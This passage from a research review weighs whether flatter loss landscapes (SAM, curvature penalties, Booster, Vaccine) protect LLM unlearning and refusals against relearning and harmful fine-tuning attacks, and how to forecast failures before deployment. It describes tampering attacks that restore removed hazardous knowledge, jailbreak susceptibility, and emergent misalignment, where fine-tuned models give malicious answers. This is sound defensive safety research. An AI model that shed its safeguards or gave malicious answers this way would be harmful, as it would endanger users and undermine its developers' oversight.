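Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. In this example, the earlier model with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² starts at (2, 0.6), and ρ and η are both 0.1. The gradient there is (0.12, 0.40), so SAM moves uphill to about (2.03, 0.70), where the gradient is (0.29, 0.83).

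| | Ordinary step | SAM step |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | (1.988, 0.560) | (1.971, 0.517) |
| Product, which should be 1 | 1.113 | 1.018 |
| Fall in w₁² − w₂², from 3.64 | 0.0015 | 0.0205 |

This model is flattest when w₁ and w₂ are equal in size, so the last row shows the flattening. The SAM step reduces the imbalance between them about 14 times as much as the ordinary step does.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) explain how SAM is linked to curvature in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. For small ρ, the gradient at the higher point is approximately g + ρHv, where g is the current training gradient, H is the Hessian and v is the direction of g. SAM therefore responds to curvature along v, which may differ from the direction in which someone later fine-tunes the model.

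### Flatter pretraining and forgetting

The best evidence that flattening helps comes from *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, published in May 2026. The researchers pretrained models with 20 to 150 million parameters on up to 192 billion tokens, using either SAM or AdamW. They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets at many learning rates, and compared how much the pretraining loss rose in models that learned the new task equally well.

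When a 60-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on code, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 after SAM and 0.5 after AdamW. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. The advantage was smallest on Tülu-3, a collection of instructions that the researchers suggest is more like the pretraining data.

SAM models forgot less than other models with the same pretraining loss. The researchers made this comparison to check whether SAM helped only by slowing training down, since models become easier to damage when pretraining goes on for very long. The result also means that a model's fragility could not be judged from its loss before fine-tuning.

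They also measured curvature along the path each model actually took:

directional sharpness = ΔᵀHΔ / ‖Δ‖²

where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. It was lower after SAM. It also fell steadily as the peak learning rate in pretraining rose, and higher rates reduced forgetting too, even when they made the original model worse. The researchers attribute SAM's benefit to this flattening rather than to shorter fine-tuning steps.

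Curvature was less accurate at predicting how much damage occurred. The second-order formula usually overestimated forgetting, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate. The error was also larger for AdamW models than for the less fragile SAM models.

SAM roughly doubles the computation per update, so the researchers also tried using it only at the end of training. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the developers' usual method. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored 42.9 on general benchmarks, slightly below the other version's 43.2. After fine-tuning, it had lost 31% less performance on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on Tülu-3. The paper's conclusion reports no improvement on MusicPile, a music dataset, but its results section describes the SAM version as more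 robust on all four datasets.

These experiments measure general forgetting, not safety. A model could stop refusing harmful requests while its benchmark scores and pretraining loss hold steady. The benefit may also depend on SAM's radius, as it did in Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2 models.

### Unlearning that survives relearning

Unlearning, which is closer to safety, tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make biological weapons, while leaving the rest intact. A relearning attack fine-tunes the model on some of the removed material to bring the knowledge back.

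Fan and colleagues treat the climbing step of SAM as a simulated relearning attack:

minimise over θ: [largest forget loss within ρ of θ] + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss is low when it has kept everything else. They combined SAM with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. They also tried penalising curvature directly and adding random noise to the weights. The table gives the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Lower is better, and random guessing would give about 25%.

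| Relearning attack | NPO | With SAM | With curvature penalty | With random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 25% | 26% |
| 20 examples, 1 pass | 43% | 30% | 38% | 35% |
| 20 examples, 2 passes | 60% | 37% | 41% | 54% |
| 20 examples, 3 passes | 63% | 41% | 48% | 58% |
| 40 examples, 1 pass | 61% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| 60 examples, 1 pass | 63% | 55% | 57% | 59% |

SAM helped in every attack. Its advantage over plain NPO was 22 points when the attacker trained on 20 examples three times, but only 8 points when the attacker trained on 60 different examples once. Both attacks used 60 examples in total, counting repeats, so the variety of the data matters as well as the amount of training. SAM also helped when the attacker fine-tuned on unrelated news, mathematics or film reviews, which is more like ordinary use.

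#### A longer attack

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, gave the attacker far more training. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the removed facts for up to 100 passes, then tested the models on the other 20%. They combined SAM with several unlearning methods. RMU pushes the model's activations towards a random vector, and MLP Breaking makes the outputs of feed-forward blocks unlike the originals. CIR can be added to either method and filters widely shared directions out of each update. The table shows accuracy after relearning.

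| Unlearning method | Cyber, no SAM | Cyber, SAM | Biology, no SAM | Biology, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1% | 57.7% | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.5% | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5% | 49.2% | 47.6% | 33.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 28.5% | 29.7% | 31.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions, so the attack completely reversed NPO's effect on them, with or without SAM. The largest gain, for RMU with CIR on biology, came with a drop in the MMLU general knowledge score from 63.7% to 57.2%.

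Xiao and colleagues call SAM's benefits limited and inconsistent. That is fair for NPO, but on the cybersecurity questions SAM produced the lowest accuracy after relearning of any method, including their own. Their full results include 18 comparisons with and without SAM. Two of the SAM results, for different datasets, are identical in all five reported figures, so at least one is probably a copying error. In the other 16 comparisons, SAM reduced accuracy after relearning in 12, but by more than 3 points in only five.

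#### Unlearning false descriptions

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to stop a model from describing objects that are not in an image. It compares EFUF, an existing unlearning method, with SARE, which adds a SAM step aimed at these false descriptions. The table shows the share of captions that mention an object not in the image.

| Model and method | After unlearning | After 140 relearning examples | After LoRA fine-tuning |
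|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, EFUF | 41.8% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA, SARE | 34.4% | 34.6% | 37.9% |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 43.6% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 37.3% | 45.8% | 47.2% |

SARE nearly stopped relearning in LLaVA but only about halved the rise in false descriptions in mPLUG-Owl. It also started with fewer false descriptions in both models, so comparing only the final figures would exaggerate how much more durable it was.

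### Perturbing the model during safety training

Other defences apply a similar idea when a developer first teaches a model to refuse. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal embeddings during this training, so that it learns to refuse despite the disturbance. T-Vaccine does this only in layers that seem important for safety. Booster simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model for how much that step would lower its loss on answers that comply with dangerous requests.

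Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, describe the target as a flat harmful loss:

harmful sharpness = harmful loss at θ − lowest harmful loss within ρ of θ

SAM limits how much a low loss can rise near the current weights, whereas this measure is how much a high loss can fall. For small ρ, the measure is approximately ρ times the length of the harmful gradient, so "flat" here mainly means a gentle slope rather than low curvature. A gentle slope slows the start of harmful fine-tuning, but the slope may become steeper as the weights move.

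Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, 80% of them school mathematics and 20% harmful. When the model had first received ordinary safety training, 23.9% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful after fine-tuning. Flattening alone reduced the share to 13.0%. The full Antibody method, which also gives suspicious examples less weight during fine-tuning, reduced it to 1.2%. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can apply that weighting, but someone who downloads the model can leave it out.

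Flattening alone did no better than Booster, which reduced the share to 9.1% in the same test. Nguyen and colleagues show that the two flattening updates are the same if the strength of the penalty stays constant. Booster's results at other doses are therefore also evidence about flattening:

| Harmful share of the fine-tuning data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
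| 5% | 10.7% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 15.6% | 13.1% | 2.9% |
| 15% | 19.1% | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 23.6% | 9.1% |
| 25% | 27.9% | 29.3% | 13.5% |

Booster prevented 84% of the harmful answers at the lowest dose and 52% at the highest. It also became much less effective as the number of passes or the learning rate increased. Vaccine gave some protection at low doses and none at high ones. Across four fine-tuning datasets, an average of 40.9% of answers from models trained with Vaccine were harmful, compared with 33.6% from models with ordinary safety training.

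#### Attackers who tune their settings

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *TamperBench*. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of fine-tuning settings and kept the most harmful result that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a general-knowledge test. They scored answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, with more useful answers scoring higher.

With default settings, Booster changed the average score under malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' general-knowledge scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but their average harmfulness under attack was still at least 0.70.

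Hossain and colleagues then tuned Booster's settings against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. The tuned version reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Every version still scored at least 0.82 against a full-strength LoRA attack.

### Why protection runs out

A defence that only slows relearning would produce this pattern. Xiao and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the original weights sit at the bottom of a quadratic valley of the relearning loss. If unlearning moves the weights along a direction with curvature λ, the share of that movement left after T relearning steps is about

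e^(−ηλT)

Suppose that ordinary unlearning loses 90% of its effect in 100 steps, and that a defence reduces the relevant curvature to a quarter.

| Relearning steps | Recovered without the defence | Recovered with it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 13% |
| 100 | 90% | 44% |
| 400 | 99.99% | 90% |
| 1,600 | Almost 100% | 99.99% |

The defence would look very effective in a test at 100 steps but show no benefit at 1,600, and an attacker can choose to train for the full 1,600. A flatter model could still help against accidental damage from a short fine-tuning run on harmless data.

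The λ in this calculation describes the relearning loss around the original model, where the attack ends up, whereas SAM flattens the forget loss around the unlearned model, where the attack starts. Fan and colleagues set SAM's radius to 0.01. In a different model of similar size, Chen and colleagues measured fine-tuning runs that moved the weights by 0.071 to 3.14, roughly 7 to 300 times that radius. Most of a path that long would lie outside the neighbourhood that SAM directly tests.

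A larger radius doesn't simply solve this. Fan and colleagues found that a radius of 0.1 interfered with unlearning, while 0.001 gave little protection.

They also plotted the loss around their unlearned models, and the plots were visibly smoother with SAM. But they plotted it along random directions, which can miss the few that fine-tuning uses. The plots therefore show a change in the landscape without establishing that it became flat along the attack's path. Directional sharpness is better evidence because it uses the weight change from a real fine-tuning run.

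### Other ways SAM could help

SAM may also change what the model learns. When Fan and colleagues used adversarial prompts to attack a model trained with NPO, the first few words of its answers stayed close to the original model's. Adding SAM made these words differ more, and the model resisted the prompts better. This change could also make relearning harder, regardless of curvature. Penalising curvature directly protected the model less than SAM did in every relearning attack Fan and colleagues report, although they may have tuned one method better than the other.

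Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, suggest that SAM could also help by protecting useful knowledge, which lets the developer push harder on forgetting. SAM usually helps a network avoid memorising noise. They prove that, in a simplified image classifier, it keeps this advantage on data the model should retain but loses it on data the model should forget. Their most effective method used SAM on the retained data but deliberately increased sharpness on the data to be forgotten. This shows that flatter is not always better in unlearning, but it doesn't contradict the relearning results, because it concerns how completely image classifiers forget.

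General damage to a model can also look like durable unlearning. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, found that if unlearning with NPO and SAM went on too long, the model could lose almost all the knowledge it was supposed to keep. They saw a similar collapse during relearning. A model in that state may fail to recover dangerous knowledge because it can no longer answer much at all. Their method adds smoothing in activation space and tries to reduce conflict between the gradients for forgetting and retaining.

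Xiao and colleagues attribute the durability of unlearning to which directions it changes in the model's activations. They found that most methods mainly change the few directions in which activations vary most, and that relearning often reverses over 90% of those changes. Their theory predicts that relearning reverses changes faster in directions with more variance. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning will have reversed only about 2% of the change in the second by the time it has reversed 90% of the change in the first. Unlearning lasted longer when they moved the changes into low-variance directions, without using SAM.

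### Could a measurement have predicted these results?

None of the relearning or harmful fine-tuning studies above ranked models by measured curvature and then checked whether the flatter ones stayed safe longer. Their results support training methods that use nearby perturbations, but they don't establish a sharpness threshold for safe release.

The pretraining experiments come closer, since directional sharpness was lower in the models that forgot less. But directional sharpness, like the Overlap Score, can only be calculated after fine-tuning. To forecast forgetting, a developer would have to replace the actual change in weights with a prediction of it, such as the first gradient on the planned data. The researchers could use their more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs to test whether this works on datasets they did not use to choose the measure.

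Here too, measuring only the starting model would not be enough, because the result also depends on the dataset or attack used afterwards. The same SAM-trained OLMo model forgot less on three datasets but apparently not on MusicPile. The same tuned Booster version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 under the weak attack and at least 0.82 under the strong one.

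## Would a geometric alarm beat cheaper tests?

A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning will break a model's refusals can fine-tune a copy and ask it harmful questions. This leaves the original weights unchanged, and users aren't exposed to any damage unless the developer deploys the copy. If the copy passes, the developer can deploy it. For someone who controls the training run, an alarm that sounds beforehand can therefore save only the compute for training and testing.

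Short fine-tuning runs take little compute, so a geometric alarm can't save much. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples, as in the main safety experiments, takes 100 gradients, one per example. Computing an empirical Fisher on 100 safety prompts also takes 100 gradients, and power iteration takes far more.

Testing a copy also produces errors. If a model's true rate of answering requests is 5%, a test of 300 requests will usually measure a rate between about 2.5% and 7.5%. The test will also miss any behaviour it doesn't cover.

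### A short trial run

When full runs are long, a developer can train briefly and extrapolate. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) did this for more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each trial lasted 100 steps and took about 8 minutes, compared with about 3 GPU-hours for a full run. The researchers recorded ten features of each trial, including the loss, the length of the gradient and a simple measure of flatness (the rise in loss after a small random change to the weights). They then trained decision trees to predict the final MMLU score from these and 14 features of the dataset, such as the share of near-duplicates.

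The predictor's typical error was 1.47 percentage points on 370 runs not used to train it. Flatness and the stability of the loss were the two most influential features. This is good evidence that a quick flatness measurement can help forecast the result of fine-tuning, but the result measured here was general knowledge, and Luo and colleagues warn against treating their method as a safety filter.

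An influential feature may also add little to what the others already provide. A predictor using all ten trial features but no dataset features had an error of 3.38 points, slightly higher than the 3.33 of a baseline that used only the slope of the early loss curve. During development, the researchers kept any feature whose removal raised the error by more than 0.01, which is a low threshold. Retraining the final predictor without flatness would show how much flatness contributes.

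The method also needs many completed runs before it can predict anything. The researchers trained a separate predictor for Llama-3-8B on 400 runs, and its typical error was 5.02 points.

### Scoring the training data

A developer may also want to know which training examples are dangerous. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, a different team from the one behind *Safety Offset Learning*, developed a method called SQSD for this. They first fine-tune a model on harmful answers and call the resulting weight change the danger direction. Training on pairs of safer and less safe answers gives a safety direction. SQSD then takes one gradient step on each training example and calculates, for each weight matrix,

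score = (cosine with the danger direction) − (cosine with the safety direction)

The sum over all matrices is the example's risk score. It uses first-order information only, with no curvature.

To test the scores, the researchers divided harmless datasets into five groups of 1,000 examples, from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. The table gives the attack success rate for Qwen3-8B after training on groups from Dolly. SQSD appears twice because the researchers built the danger direction from two different harmful datasets. The reward model scores the safety of each example's text, and LARF compares the example's activations with those of safe and unsafe examples.

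| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD, BeaverTails direction | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| SQSD, Aegis direction | 45.3% | 28.4% | 15.5% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| LARF | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Across three models, two datasets and both danger directions, the rate fell in the right order from SQSD's highest-risk group to its lowest in 10 of 12 settings. With the reward model, it did so in only one of six. The average gap between the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups was 49.9 points for SQSD and 43.8 for the reward model. Most of that advantage came from the BeaverTails direction, which averaged 55.3 points. The Aegis direction averaged 44.5, hardly better than the reward model.

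The scores worked for LoRA, where the Overlap Score had failed, and they also transferred to full fine-tuning. When the researchers used LoRA gradients to rank examples for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell steadily from 10.7% in the riskiest group to 2.6% in the safest.

SQSD is only partly a forecast, though, because it takes its gradients partway through a pilot fine-tuning run, at a checkpoint where safety is changing quickly. In three of the 12 settings, the researchers used the third- or fourth-ranked checkpoint because, they explain, the first predicted the damage poorly. A developer couldn't make that choice without already knowing the outcomes, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Once the pilot run is finished, the developer can also test the resulting model directly, so SQSD's main benefit is in helping to identify which examples to remove.

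The same study suggests that weight drift could give a warning within a run. In Qwen3-8B, the weights moved a long way in the danger direction while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the drift had slowed. But safety declined in all six combinations of model and dataset the researchers followed, so the results can't show how often similar drift occurs in runs that stay safe.

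### Predicting jailbreaks from similar models

For jailbreaks, the least demanding alternative to a geometric alarm needs no access to the weights. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) converted each model's answers into vectors and measured how far apart the models' answers were. These distances are the "behavioral geometry" of the title, which is unrelated to the loss landscape. They predicted a new model's susceptibility from that of the models whose answers were closest to its own, then combined this prediction with the share of attacks that had succeeded in a small sample.

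The test of the combined method used 79 models, with 50 for training and 29 for testing in each of 200 random splits. The task was to identify the most vulnerable quarter of models. Accuracy was measured as the share of flagged models that really are vulnerable, averaged over different thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.25. The combined method scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, compared with a full evaluation of 2,622 prompts.

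Including the comparison with other models made the estimated attack success rate about 5 percentage points more accurate than counting successes alone when there were 5 prompts, but only 0.3 points more accurate when there were 50. A geometric alarm for jailbreaks would therefore have to compete with counting successes on 50 prompts.

Helm and colleagues also tested 100 system prompts on one small model, Gemma-3-4b-it. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, although the weights never changed. A curvature measurement made without the system prompt would be the same in all 100 cases.

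### Activations and hallucinations

Activations recorded before fine-tuning can also help predict emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues used them to account for 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.45 to 0.7. Predictions this accurate could help a developer choose which questions to ask first.

Small amounts of bad data may also shift a model's activations. In an exploratory experiment with two small Llama models, replacing 5% of the good medical advice in the training data with bad advice moved the activations 28% as far from a cleanly trained model's as training on only bad advice did. Judges saw little misalignment in the answers until at least half of the advice was bad. They may not have missed anything, because a model trained on 5% bad advice could behave well. An alarm would also have to allow for the differences between models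 trained on the same clean data with different seeds.

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, propose watching instead for an earlier behaviour, making up facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematical data with no errors, mild errors or strong errors, and tested the model every two steps. They report that, in the medical runs with errors, the model began to make up facts 18 to 22 checkpoints before it began to give malicious answers.

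That lead is hard to reconcile with their other figures. Malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, which is the seventh or eighth checkpoint, so hallucination can't have started 18 checkpoints earlier. The 18-checkpoint figure may compare different points on the two curves. Hallucination probably first appeared at most seven checkpoints before malicious answers did, and that lead comes from only two runs. In the mathematical runs, hallucination scores rose above 60 while malicious answers stayed close to zero, so the same alarm would have been false. Hallucination is still easy to check for, since the check needs only a few questions with known answers.

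The table compares what each signal requires. The last two rows are the geometric measures of Springer and colleagues.

| Signal | Access | Earliest reading | What the developer needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a copy | Answers | Any checkpoint | Test prompts and a judge |
| Short trial run | Ability to train | After 100 steps | Hundreds of completed runs |
| SQSD | Gradients | After a pilot run | Harmful data and preference data |
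| Similar models | Answers | Once the model exists | Test results for other models |
| Prompt activations | Activations | Before training | Scores from a fine-tuned model |
| Hallucination | Answers | Any checkpoint | Factual questions and a judge |
| Overlap Score | Weights and gradients | After the run | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
| Curvature coupling γ | Gradients | Before training | Safe answers to harmful prompts |

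### Rare failures and common ones

An alarm's usefulness also depends on how often fine-tuning makes a model unsafe. Suppose this happens in 20 of 1,000 runs, and an alarm flags 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. It would flag 18 unsafe runs and 98 safe ones, so only 18 of its 116 warnings would be correct.

The alarm could still be useful. The developer could test the 116 flagged runs and skip the other 884, but would miss two bad ones. If testing takes few resources, it makes more sense to test all 1,000. For half of the warnings to be correct, the alarm would have to flag fewer than 2% of the good runs.

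The table applies the same alarm to other failure rates, and compares it with a fixed answer that is the same for every run.

| Runs that break safety | Runs flagged | Flagged runs that are bad | Runs the alarm gets right | Runs the better fixed answer gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 | 16% | 900 | 980 (never sound) |
| 20% | 260 | 69% | 900 | 800 (never sound) |
| 50% | 500 | 90% | 900 | 500 (either) |
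| 95% | 860 | 99% | 900 | 950 (always sound) |

When nearly every run does damage, almost every warning is correct, but an alarm that always sounds can be right more often than one that warns only on some runs. In the experiments of Springer and colleagues, 26 of 28 runs raised the harmfulness score at least slightly, so an alarm that always sounded would be right 93% of the time. If failure means a score above 3 out of 5, only 16 runs failed, and the same alarm would be right 57% of the time. Researchers therefore need to define failure before they look at the results.

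Luo and colleagues' results show the base-rate effect, although they were looking for successful runs. When success meant an MMLU score above 65%, 19.1% of the test runs succeeded, and about 95% of the runs their method selected were successes. When they raised the threshold to 70%, only 2.9% of the runs succeeded, and the share of successes among the runs selected by the same predictor fell to about 28%.

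### A fair trial

Nobody has yet run a test that would settle whether a geometric alarm beats these alternatives. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for one in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, although they looked for signs of a different failure, in which a language model gets stuck repeating itself. They set each alarm's threshold on one set of answers so that it would flag at most 5% of the healthy ones, kept that threshold for the test answers, and recorded whether the alarm came before the repetition began.

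A standard accuracy measure did not show which tests gave advance warning. Every answer that got stuck repeating itself ran to the length limit. In the Apertus model, a rule that flagged only the last token of answers that reached the limit scored 0.999 out of 1 at separating bad answers from good ones, but it never gave advance warning. A simple probe of the model's activations scored almost the same, and its first alarm came before the repetition 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random alarms.

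A test of geometric alarms could work in much the same way, with checkpoints in place of tokens. The researchers would decide in advance what attack success rate or misalignment rate counts as a failure, and the first checkpoint above that rate would mark the start of the failure. They should set the false-alarm rate for the whole run rather than for each checkpoint. If an alarm independently has a 1% chance of going off by mistake at each of 25 checkpoints, it will flag about 22% of safe runs.

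Random alarms are an important comparison because an alarm can come before a failure by luck. If a run fails at the twentieth of 25 checkpoints, an alarm that sounds at one random checkpoint has a 76% chance of coming before the failure.

The trial would need many runs, including plenty that stay safe. If an alarm catches 18 of 20 failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. At a 2% failure rate, finding 20 failures would take about 1,000 runs, or about 3,000 GPU-hours if each run takes as long as those of Luo and colleagues. Researchers could use fewer runs by including a larger share of risky datasets, then adjusting the results to a realistic failure rate.

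The runs should cover several model families, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Within each group, the learning rate, batch size and number of updates should match, so that differences in these settings can't explain the alarm's success. Some datasets and at least one model family should stay out of the data used to set the thresholds, because an alarm can be less reliable on unfamiliar data. De Negri and colleagues found that, on familiar kinds of prompt, their probe of Llama's activations warned in advance in 59% of the cases it flagged, compared with 20% on unfamiliar kinds.

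The last requirement is to test what geometry adds. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) keeps the predictor and its training procedure the same and changes only the inputs. Researchers could do the same with three versions of one predictor. The first would use the training settings, the training loss, the loss on refusals and the size of the weight change. The second would use only curvature, and the third would use all of these inputs. If the third didn't catch more failures than the first at the same false-alarm rate, there would be no practical reason to measure curvature.

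All three should use only information available at the same moment. Otherwise a measure that needs the finished weights, such as the Overlap Score, would have an unfair advantage over one taken at the start.

### Where geometry could still win

Springer and colleagues treat alignment as a collection of separate skills, each defined by a dataset of prompts and ideal answers. They need such a dataset to compute their Fisher matrix, but a developer who has one can simply give the prompts to the fine-tuned model. The need for safety data therefore removes most of the advantage of a geometric alarm, which would be most appealing for behaviours that nobody knows how to test for.

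A developer could instead calculate the Fisher information on ordinary conversations, using the model's own answers. This needs no safety data, but it measures how much the model changes, not whether it changes for the worse. After a training run, the developer can measure that change directly by comparing the model's output probabilities before and after. This is more accurate than a second-order approximation and needs only forward passes.

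Curvature on known prompts might still predict bad behaviour on unknown ones, but so might ordinary tests. Helm and colleagues found that models' answers to harmless prompts predicted their susceptibility to jailbreaks about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts did.

A geometric alarm has a better chance of beating other tests when a developer releases a model's weights and can't foresee how others will fine-tune it. Testing properly whether the model's safeguards survive fine-tuning takes many runs, as in *TamperBench*. A curvature measurement could replace many of those runs if it ranked models by how well their safeguards survived, and did so better than simpler measures such as the loss on refusals. Even then, a good average result wouldn't rule out a single attack that works.

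A geometric alarm could also help a company that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers and wants to screen their datasets. A 100-step trial with batches of 8 to 32 examples processes 800 to 3,200 examples per dataset. Estimating the curvature coupling γ could take less work. The company could compute the Hessian-vector product Hg on a small sample of the customer's data, then move the weights slightly forwards and backwards along Hg and record how the probability of each safe answer changes. With 100 safe answers, the second step takes 200 forward passes. The company could then run trials on the datasets with the highest γ. It would first need to find out whether γ ranks datasets any better than the initial gradient does.
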